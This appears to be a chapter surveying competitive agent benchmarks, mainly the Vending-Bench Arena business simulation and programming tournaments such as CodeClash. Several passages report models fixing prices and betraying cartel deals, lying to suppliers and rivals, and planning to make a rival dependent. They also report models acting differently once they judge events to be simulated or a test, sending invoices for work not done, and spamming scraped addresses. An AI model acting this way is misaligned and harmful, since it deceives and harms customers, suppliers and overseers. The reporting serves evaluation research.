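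The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

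The agent's money is both its score and its budget. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine, or $730 over the year. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the simulation ends early for any agent that misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The starting money also limits the first order to 333 drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and an agent that overpays for that order has less to spend on the next.

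The agent does not pay for its own tokens. According to Andon Labs, a run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide from the company's talk at AI Engineer (2026) lists Vending-Bench 2 at about 2,000 turns and the other agent benchmarks at 175 or fewer. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year costs $810 in real fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra had the highest average balance in September 2026, with $15,515 in simulated money, and Sol came second with $14,428.

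### Competitors at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, and each has its own score. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. They know their competitors are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine. An agent can cut prices to hurt a rival, supply a rival with stock, or make an agreement and break it.

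In a simple example, two sellers pay 1 for each item, and 100 buyers each buy one item from the cheaper seller. If both sellers charge 3, they split the buyers and each earns 50 × (3 − 1) = 100. If one cuts its price to 2.90, it sells to everyone and earns 100 × 1.90 = 190, while the other earns nothing. If the second seller also cuts to 2.90, each earns 95, and either can gain by undercutting again. As they keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards the cost of 1, and each earns 5 when both charge 1.10.

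A seller can earn more than another without running its shop better. One may earn 100 and another 5, even if both buy at the same cost and keep their shelves full, just because the first has a rival that left its price at 3. The extra profit comes from the buyers, who pay 300 in total when the price is 3 and 110 when it is 1.10. Self-play scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Copies of a model that score higher in Hanabi are better teammates, whereas copies that earn 200 between them in this market may only be better at keeping prices high.

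Sellers who keep prices high together, by agreement or by an unspoken understanding, are colluding, and a group with such an agreement is a cartel. Collusion can be in each seller's own interest if the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose that undercutting starts a permanent price war in which nobody makes a profit, and that after each day the market continues with probability q. Undercutting earns 190 once. Keeping the price at 3 earns 100 a day for an average of 1/(1 − q) days, so it pays better when

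100 / (1 − q) > 190,

which means when q is above about 0.47.

Because the Arena closes on a fixed date, sellers have no future profits to protect on the last day, so each should undercut the others. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold the price the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. In theory, perfectly rational sellers should therefore never form cartels in the Arena, but some models do.

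### The standings in September 2026

The newest Arena results that Andon Labs reports come from four games between three models. Each model also ran the machine alone six times.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

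Competition reduced every model's balance, and Opus 5.5 lost the least. Grok 4.7 was $1,302 ahead of Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, and $164 behind it in the Arena. Opus 5.5 may cope better with competitors, but four games are too few to tell.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, which is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If three equal models play four games, each has a 4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 1/9 chance of winning at least three. Only one model can win that many, so the chance that one of them does is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3.

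The balances support a similar conclusion. If the margins on the solo leaderboard are standard errors, one run's result has a standard deviation of roughly $2,500. Assuming the same figure applies in the Arena and the models' results are independent, GPT-6 Sol's Arena lead of $2,436 over Opus 5.5 is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Its solo lead of $5,193 is about 3.6. The evidence that GPT-6 Sol runs a better business therefore comes mainly from its solo games. Deciding between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 in the Arena would take about 1,800 games if the true gap is $164. The fees for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 alone would exceed $1 million at their solo rates.

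Balances from different rounds are not comparable either. In the July 2026 round, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Opus 5.5's $8,094 in September came against different rivals, which did not fix prices, so the higher balance does not show that it is a better competitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Price-fixing

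Price-fixing has appeared in the Arena repeatedly since early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the site Claude World. In five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

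GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its rivals in July, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer chose the cheapest machine, three sellers charging $2.15 would split the profit on 100 bottles and earn about $22 each. By charging one cent less, Sol would sell all 100 and earn $64. The simulated customers may be less sensitive to a one-cent difference, in which case Sol gained less.

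The table shows how the three rounds ended and who colluded.

| Round in 2026 | Order of finish | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and undercut it |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | None |

No seller won any of these rounds by keeping to a cartel. The pricing example suggests why. When two of three sellers agree to charge 3, the third can charge 2.90 and take every customer, so the seller that stays outside the cartel or cheats benefits most. GPT-5.5's refusal may have been profitable as well as honest. The July result also fits this explanation, since Opus 5 averaged about $1,560 more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but finished about $400 behind it in the Arena. However, three rounds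 are little evidence, and in September GPT-6 Sol won with no cartel to exploit.

It is hard to tell from so few games how prone a model is to collude, so Andon Labs ran more business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. However, even after Andon Labs adjusted for email volume, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

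Removing email from the Arena would not rule out collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pricing agents that could not message each other into simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war. The same risk keeps the price at 3 in the repeated example. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went.

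Such unspoken collusion is harder to detect than a cartel because no seller proposes it. Unlike a real regulator, the organiser of a simulated market knows every seller's costs and how customers respond to prices. The organiser could therefore calculate the price that competing sellers would charge and report how far the agents' prices exceeded it. Publishing that figure beside each balance would help readers tell whether a high balance came from good management or from a lack of competition.

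### Lies to suppliers and rivals

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Models often misremember prices, and this rule excludes such honest mistakes. It is stricter than the standard Duffy and colleagues applied to broken promises in Diplomacy, where a badly worded order could look like a betrayal.

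All three models in the September round lied to suppliers under this definition. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its existing supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price, which would raise the profit on a can resold for $2.00 from 65 cents to $1.00. In another run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had for months charged prices about 21% lower than those it had actually paid. Grok 4.7, which was paying one wholesaler $2.55, asked that wholesaler to match $2.45 and then told another supplier that it was getting $2.45.

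Because lies like these lower costs, a model's high balance may partly reflect its willingness to lie. But a model can achieve a high balance without lying. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, the solo leader in September, never lied, and that the prices GPT-5.5 cited matched the ones it had seen.

Some models also deceived or tried to control their competitors. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The concern is the plan recorded in the model's reasoning, since the Arena's trading rules allow sales to rivals.

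Conduct can change sharply from one version of a model to the next, so an older model's record is a poor guide to its successor's behavior. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it continued to lie to suppliers and refuse customers refunds, which shows that a good record on one kind of misconduct is a poor guide to another. OpenAI's models got worse, and GPT-6 Sol was the first of them that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

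Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model and fewer cartels than its predecessors had formed, but also much lower earnings. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, though this gap is smaller than the ±$2,094 margin on Opus 5's average. These results do not show that honesty lowers earnings. Giving up cartels cannot explain the lower earnings, because they come from solo runs, where there are no competitors to collude with.

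### Models that recognise the simulation

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 make profit the only measure of success, and the Arena's rules let agents cooperate, so price-fixing there could count as a legal move, like a lie in Werewolf. But the models do not always treat it as one. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered it again as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The instructions also do not explain why Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 never did, so the models themselves must differ in some way.

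A stronger reason for caution is that a model may behave differently because its reasoning takes into account that no real person will lose money. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark itself. It recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a measure of how strongly demand responds to price, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

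This knowledge did not help Fable 5.2 much, and it came twelfth in the solo ranking. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly right, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands. But an agent that treats every event as a test may run a business worse than one that takes events at face value, so the score may understate how well the model would run a business it believed to be real.

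Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests that the model's limits may depend more on how easy an offence is to detect than on how much harm it does. Training that discouraged fraud more often than price-fixing would produce the same pattern. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the offence the same and telling the agent in half the runs that an auditor reads every email. If detection matters, collusion should fall in those runs.

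### Markets where agents also buy

Vending-Bench simulates its customers, but agents can also buy things on people's behalf. How well these agents choose will affect how sellers compete.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is an open-source simulation of a market where many agents search, send messages and trade at the same time. Microsoft argues that research on one agent, or on two agents negotiating, misses what happens in such markets. Assistant agents act for customers, and Service agents act for businesses. An Assistant looks for businesses that might meet its customer's request, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and accepts one.

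*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which introduced the simulation, found that leading models could come close to the best possible welfare (the total benefit from the trades), but only when the search tool worked ideally. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers.

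A bias of this size would change the pricing example. Suppose the 100 buyers are now agents, each ten times as likely to accept the first proposal as the second, whatever the price. A seller that charges 3 and always replies first gets about 91 of the buyers and earns 182. A seller that charges 2.90 and replies second gets 9 and earns about 17. Sellers then have a reason to invest in speed but little reason to undercut each other, so prices could stay high without any collusion.

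The simulation also tested whether sellers could manipulate the buyers' agents, with tactics ranging from false credentials to commands hidden in messages. A summary by Berkowitz reports that only a few models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, resisted every tactic. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist better. The bias towards first proposals is probably easier to remove, since a harness could collect proposals for a few minutes and then show them to the agent in random order.

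When agents act on both sides of a market, it is harder to attribute a result to one model, because every price depends on two models and the search tool. Anthropic's Project Deal reduced this problem by assigning models to people at random. Vending-Bench Arena could use a similar approach by running the same simulated year several times and replacing one competitor each time. The change in the remaining models' balances would show how much each score depends on the competitors.

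### Real money and short runs

Two experiments in 2026 gave agents real money and real customers, which removes the doubt about whether a model is only role-playing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a web host and an email address, and ran for 77 hours from 30 November without human help. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

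All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would give the highest profit, which Andon Labs attributes more to pessimism than to data. A ranking by sales would have put Claude Fable 5.2 far ahead. Vending-Bench avoids rewarding inaction by charging a daily fee that bankrupts an idle agent.

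The 77-hour run made inaction look better than a longer one would have. A new business usually pays for its website and advertising first and recovers the money later, if at all, so the run included all of those early costs but missed most of the income they might bring.

The ranking is uncertain even as a measure of losses. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, accounts for half of Fable 5.2's total loss. The $113 gap between Fable 5.2's average loss and Astra's has a standard error of about $88, so chance could explain it. If the averages and spread stayed the same, about 12 businesses per model would make the gap statistically significant.

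Running more businesses in the same week would still test agents in only one market. All 15 opened just as the Christmas season began, and one of the two best sellers was called Santa Picked Up. An agent with the same idea in February might sell nothing. The organisers would need to repeat the test at different times of year and with different kinds of product to support a general claim about a model's business ability.

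The models also barely competed with each other. They started with equal money but sold different things to different people, so replacing Gemini 4 Neon with another model would have left the other ten results almost unchanged. That makes the scores easier to attribute to each model than scores in the Arena, where one price cut can badly hurt a rival's results for the year. But it also means the experiment can't show how an agent responds to competition.

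The other experiment shows that models also misbehave outside simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The testers voided the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an internet forum and sent them spam.

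These were different models from the ones that fixed prices in the Arena, so their behavior does not prove that Fable 5 or Opus 5 would collude over real goods. It does weaken the argument that models misbehave only when they know nobody can be hurt. Most of the agents spent most of the 72 hours asleep, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The seven agents used about $2,800 of computation, or $400 each, to spend $360 in total on their businesses. If they had paid for their own tokens, their $300 would have run out before the end.

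## Tournaments between programs that models write

In a programming tournament, a model writes a program that plays without further input. Programs play quickly and cheaply, whereas long contests are expensive when an agent makes every decision itself, as it does when running a shop or playing poker. An arena can therefore repeat a match between programs a thousand times and remove most of the effect of luck. The result depends on how well the model develops software, which includes finding out why its program's last version lost and testing the next one.

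### One round of CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) had eight models compete in pairs in six programming games, most of which human programmers already played. In BattleSnake, each program steers a snake that has to survive on a grid. In Core War, programs try to crash each other in shared memory. Halite involves collecting resources and territory, RoboCode is a tank battle, and RobotRumble pits two teams of robots against each other. The sixth game is no-limit Texas Hold'em.

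Both models start with the same folder, which holds the game's documentation, the software that runs the game and a simple working player. Each round begins with an editing phase of at most 30 turns and $1 in model fees. On each turn, the model writes a thought and one terminal command, and the harness returns the command's output.

After losing a round of BattleSnake, a model can search the logs of the lost games and might find that its snake usually died in a dead end. It could then guess that its program ignores how much free space lies ahead, add a check for this, play the new version against the old one a few hundred times, and keep the new one if it wins more often. The instructions suggest building analysis tools and testing variants, but none of these steps is required, and a model may change a few lines and stop.

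When the editing phase ends, the arena takes whatever code is in each model's folder. A program that doesn't run loses the round, and if neither runs, the round is a tie. Otherwise the two programs usually play 1,000 games, with seats shuffled at random, and the one with the better result wins the round. The harness then copies the logs into both folders. The models can't see each other's code, and they keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they wrote into their own folders.

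A tournament has 15 rounds, and the model that wins more of them wins the tournament. Each of the study's 28 pairs of models played ten tournaments in each of six games, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

Because each round has so many games, a slightly better program wins most rounds. If the games are independent and have no draws, a program with a 52% chance of winning each game will win about 89% of rounds, and one with a 55% chance will win more than 99.9%.

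### Ratings in six games

The ratings use the Elo formula, with an average of 1200. The table shows each model's overall rating and its best and worst games.

| Model | Overall | Best game | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | Core War, 1641 | Poker, 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | Poker, 1599 | Core War, 1199 |
| o3 | 1343 | Halite, 1576 | Poker, 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | RobotRumble, 1361 | RoboCode, 1033 |
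| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | Poker, 1429 | Core War, 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | RoboCode, 1315 | Poker, 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | Core War, 1170 | Halite, 824 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | RobotRumble, 1057 | Halite, 784 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 29 points above GPT-5 overall, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 54% in tournaments between them. The expected results differ widely by game. Based on the ratings for each game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win about 93% of Core War tournaments against GPT-5 and lose about 88% of poker tournaments, so a different choice of six games could easily have put GPT-5 first.

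Writing a program that plays well is also a different skill from playing well directly. GPT-5 mini wrote the second-best poker programs, but it lost more chips than any other model when it played hand by hand in Game Arena. The opponents differed between the two settings, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The models rarely reversed a bad start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss, and o3's rate fell from 65% to 26%. Yang, Lieret and colleagues attribute this to an inability to rethink a failing strategy, but a gap like this would appear even if losing had no effect on the model. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds against 70% of its opponents and 15% against the rest. It wins 71% overall, but most of its losses come against the stronger opponents, so it wins only 25% of the rounds after a loss. The figures suggest that further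 editing seldom changes which program is better, but they are poor evidence that a defeat makes the next edit worse.

### Edits without evidence or tests

Yang, Lieret and colleagues had GPT-5 read the records of the editing phases and judge whether each model had grounds for its changes and whether it had tested them. Three of the researchers also labelled 100 records, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority label on 91% of records for the first question and 94% for the second.

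Every model except the two Claude Sonnets edited its program without support from logs, analyses or tests in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. Many models read only the first lines of a log or only calculated the last round's win rate, which shows whether a model is losing but not what to fix.

Some models also gave unsupported explanations for their losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 46% of BattleSnake rounds, often after reading the start of a log that didn't show how the game ended. Across all six games, the figure was about 17%. Whether an explanation is supported is the hardest of the judgements to make, and GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on 88% of records.

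Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%. A test could be a set of trial games that the new version won, or a check of the specific behaviour that had changed. These rates are slightly too high, because rounds in which a model left its player unchanged also counted as tested.

The failures had little to do with the models' ability to use the computer. More than 85% of their commands worked, and after a failed command the next one succeeded over 80% of the time. The models often did not run tests, even though they could.

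The ranking gives only weak support to the idea that more testing would have won more rounds. The two models that tested most came first and second, but o3 came a close third while testing rarely and usually editing without evidence. One possible reason is that o3 changed about 51 lines a round, compared with more than 400 for the Claude models, and a small edit is less likely to break something. A comparison of eight models can't separate the effect of testing from that of their other differences. A better experiment would take one model and have the harness reject any version that failed to beat the previous one in trial games. If the model then won more tournaments than it did without this rule, it had been losing rounds because it skipped tests.

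### Folders that fill with unused files

In CodeClash, the number of files grew almost linearly from round to round, whereas in a well-kept software project it levels off once the structure is in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, 18 of which it never used after the round in which it made them. GPT-5 created 21, and 15 of those went unused after their first round. After 15 rounds of one BattleSnake tournament, Claude Sonnet 4.5's folder held 52 files, 13 of which had names beginning with "analyze_". Most of the 13 did the same job and differed only in which log they read.

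GPT-5 usually left behind fewer files than its average suggests, because in some Core War tournaments it produced a great many output files and never deleted them. o3 created fewer than five files per tournament.

Some of these files served a purpose, since the folder is a model's only memory and taking notes creates more files. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 used up turns rewriting the same analysis script, which a model with a good memory system would have kept and run on each new log.

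The model with the most files ranked first, so untidiness did not visibly hurt results. Fifteen rounds may be too few for the harm to show. In longer projects, duplicate files cause problems when someone corrects one copy and misses the others. The score also doesn't measure whether another programmer could understand the code, so it rewards cleaning up only when that helps the model win.

### Human programs and the models of 2026

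Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in CodeClash, did not win a single round against a program written by a skilled human player, even though the program never changed. Yang, Lieret and colleagues later added two ladders of human-written programs, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, which a model climbs by beating one opponent after another. None of the models they report completed either ladder. Using a more elaborate harness changed the results by at most two places.

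These models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AAArena, which uses twelve games from Tsinghua University's annual programming competition and 1,920 programs from past contests. A model can play up to 128 practice matches against opponents it chooses, with detailed replays, and can enter its program against the whole pool up to 16 times. Its result is the best rank achieved by any version of its program, and the published figure is the median of three runs.

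Claude Opus 5.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, ranked first in six of the twelve games. No model ranked first in the other six, but Opus 5.5 came close in several.

| Game | Human programs | Opus 5.5's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dorado | 323 | 2 |
| AntWar | 114 | 5 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 5 |
| Miracle | 253 | 6 |
| Generals | 197 | 10 |
| LOTA | 200 | 15 |

Even its worst result places it in the top 8% of the pool. That may overstate how many people it would beat, since the pool is made up of programs and one contestant may have entered several.

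Yang, Liu and colleagues note that the models generally did worse in games with longer rules. At least one model ranked first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the other six. The size of the pool may explain part of this, since it is harder to rank first among more programs. The games with shorter rules have an average of 98 human programs, and the others have an average of 222.

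StarCraft remains much harder. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. Against the three strongest human-written programs, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games, or roughly 19 of 270. The one-hour limit partly explains this result, and a longer limit might narrow the gap. However, the matches used only three two-player maps, and McPheeters considers real tournaments between human-written programs significantly harder.

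The best current models can write programs that beat every archived entry in some student competitions, so the shutout in CodeClash no longer describes how models compare with human programmers. But what they write in an hour is still far weaker than the best StarCraft programs.

### Improvement over repeated rounds

In AAArena, GLM-5.3 rose from 41st place to third in the game Dorado by revising its program based on evidence. In this game, two players mine gold, recruit heroes and try to destroy each other's base. GLM-5.3 found that its program counted dead miners as still at work and sent several heroes to the same mine, although extra miners there produce no extra gold. Correcting these errors and tracking when each mine was open brought it to 14th. It then rose to third by spending its upgrades on two heroes instead of spreading them out.

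Two other ideas failed, with a team of four heroes dropping the program to 46th and unconditional use of a special ability dropping it to 43rd. After these failures, GLM-5.3 restored its best version before trying something else, and a more cautious rule for counterattacks eventually took the program to second place. Such experiments are safe because only the best version counts toward the score, whereas in CodeClash a bad edit loses the model the round.

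In three of the twelve games, the same model made little progress after its initial gains, so feedback and a large budget don't guarantee continued improvement.

In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to score improvement separately from initial skill. Their agents write programs that play Gomoku (five in a row), Texas Hold'em, chess and bridge, and usually submit four versions. After each round, every agent receives the match logs, the ranking and its rivals' code. An agent's base score is the average win rate of its first version against the other agents' first versions.

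Measuring improvement is harder, because the rivals improve too. If two programs get better at the same pace, each still wins half its games. Fu and colleagues avoid this by playing every version from every round against all the others. If G₁ to G₄ are the average win rates of an agent's four versions against this common field, the improvement score is the slope of the straight line that best fits them:

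slope = (−1.5G₁ − 0.5G₂ + 0.5G₃ + 1.5G₄) / 5.

An agent whose versions score 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.65 has a slope of 0.07, or a gain of about seven percentage points per round. A positive slope means that later versions did better against the same opponents.

Models that wrote good first versions often failed to improve them. With a minimal harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a base score of 0.25 in Gomoku but gained 0.156 a round. Qwen3 started at 0.85 in the same game and lost 0.196 a round. In chess, two of the eleven entries improved and eight got worse. Fu and colleagues conclude that the ability to improve is distinct from the ability to write a good first version.

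The scoring could produce some of this pattern. A program that wins 90% of its games has little room to improve. A lucky first version also raises the base score and lowers the slope; if luck adds 0.1 to G₁, the slope falls by 0.03. The main experiment ran each agent's sequence of versions only once, so this luck doesn't average out. Repeating the first two rounds four times produced similar rankings, which suggests that luck was limited. A cleaner design would measure the base score on one set of runs and the slope on another.

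Access to rivals' code had mixed effects. In Gomoku, when models could read the other programs as well as their own results, the score of Claude's second version rose from 0.52 to 0.95, while Gemini's fell from 0.79 to 0.12. In Texas Hold'em, Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own strategies and copied a rival's. Yang, Lieret and colleagues also let three models read their opponent's code in Core War. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99% of rounds and GPT-5 in 13%, but neither model's share of rounds won changed by more than eight points. With only ten tournaments per pair, chance could explain changes of that size.

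### Fixed tests as an alternative

Most coding benchmarks give a model a specific problem and run its answer through unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right output for a given input. The scores are easy to interpret because they don't depend on which other models took part, and a failed test points to a particular fault. CodeClash has neither advantage, but it requires the model to decide what to improve, which is a large part of ordinary software work that unit tests leave out.

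Like other fixed question sets, unit tests have a ceiling. Once a program passes every test, a faster or more robust version scores no higher. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running new models on *LiveCodeBench*, a set of competition problems, because the best models' scores are too close together. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.78% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.48%.

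A benchmark can avoid this ceiling without having models compete. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) uses a puzzle game in which players write programs for a tiny imaginary computer, and scores each working solution on its running time and on how many processors and instructions it uses. Although players had spent a decade improving their solutions, sixteen models, given 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle, found 133 new best trade-offs between the three measures, spread over 18 of the 55 puzzles. Human players improved on most of them within days. Such a score has no pass mark to saturate, and it doesn't change when a new competitor enters. But it requires a measure worth improving for its own sake, such as running time, and such measures are much harder to find for strategy.

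Tournament results may also differ from those of popular benchmarks. McPheeters found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between the StarCraft scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited average of several tests. He suggests that developers may tune their models for the best-known benchmarks. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.8. The StarCraft scores did correlate with results on olympiad programming problems, so at least one conventional type of coding test seems to measure something similar.

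### Good engineering or a program fitted to its rivals

A program can win because it is good or because it exploits the habits of its particular opponent. The clearest evidence of this difference comes from Core War, a game in which programs share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. Every program tries to make the others execute an instruction that stops them. Some scatter these instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an enemy before attacking.

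*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve such programs. The model proposes a change to an existing program, and the new version then fights. Programs compete for survival only with others that use similar amounts of memory and start similar numbers of processes, which preserves a variety of strategies. Because every version must fight before it can survive, the procedure includes the testing that models in CodeClash often skipped.

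Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs. But each alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so most did poorly against opponents other than the one they were evolved to beat.

Each new program then evolved against the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, the programs improved against human-written opponents they had not trained on, and one beat 80% of the human-written programs. The programs improved even when each trained only against the previous winner. Training against all earlier winners also produced 77% fewer three-way cycles, which Elo ratings can't represent.

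The gap between 96.3% and 27.9% affects how to interpret the CodeClash ratings. A model starts from the same simple player in every tournament and develops a new program against each rival. Its rating therefore shows that it can write programs that beat each of them, but perhaps no single program would beat them all. The tournaments are closer to Kumar and colleagues' repeated rounds than to their first experiment, because the rival's program also changes during a tournament, which probably makes the programs more general.

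An organiser could use programs from CodeClash to test how far models fit their programs to a particular rival. The test would take the first and last versions from each tournament and play both against programs from tournaments with other rivals. If the last version did better than the first only against the rival it had faced, the model had fitted its program to that rival rather than improved it in general.

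In McPheeters' first *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), the models' programs also played one another, and Elo ratings combined all the games. The second version drops those matches and reports the win rate against 13 fixed programs, so that adding a model no longer affects the others' scores. But the models can practise against the same 13 programs in the hour they are given. The number of practice games against the seven strongest was the best predictor of a model's score. That could mean that practising against strong opponents produces better programs, that stronger models choose stronger opponents, or that models learn to beat the programs used to score them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, as it practised almost entirely against weaker opponents and still scored 37, about level with the models in third and fourth place. Reserving a few strong programs for the final score would show how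 much of the skill carries over to opponents the models haven't practised against.

*RevengeBench* (2026) has a model write a program to beat one fixed opponent. When the model is shown the opponent's code, the prompt discourages tricks that would fail if that code changed slightly. Playing the finished program against slightly altered copies of the opponent would test whether the model had complied.

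Some jobs require fitting a program to a rival. Someone defending a computer network, for example, has to respond to what particular attackers are doing now. A payroll system has no opponent, so a tournament win is weaker evidence there, and evidence about maintenance matters more. Researchers could test maintenance by giving one new agent the folder from the end of a CodeClash tournament and another a tidied copy of the same program, asking both to add the same feature, and comparing their work.

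## Models that set and solve each other's problems

Researchers can let models choose the tasks, whereas in a programming tournament the organiser chooses the game. One model, the setter, writes a problem with a hidden solution. A referee checks that the setter can solve it, and a rival then tries. The models swap roles, so the contest tests both writing problems and solving them. Mathematicians once settled rivalries this way. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems, and Tartaglia solved all thirty he was given while Fior solved none.

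Suppose a setter writes 10 problems. Eight pass the check, and the rival solves 5 of those. The setter scores 3, one for each sound problem that the rival missed. Without the check, the setter would score 5, gaining 2 points from its own faulty problems because the rival can't match an official answer that is wrong.

### MathQuiz in ZeroSumEval

*ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) ran 13 models through seven games in more than 7,000 simulations. The games were chess, poker, the bluffing game Liar's Dice, Debate, MathQuiz and two security games, Gandalf and PyJail. In MathQuiz, one model plays a teacher who sets a question and the other plays the student.

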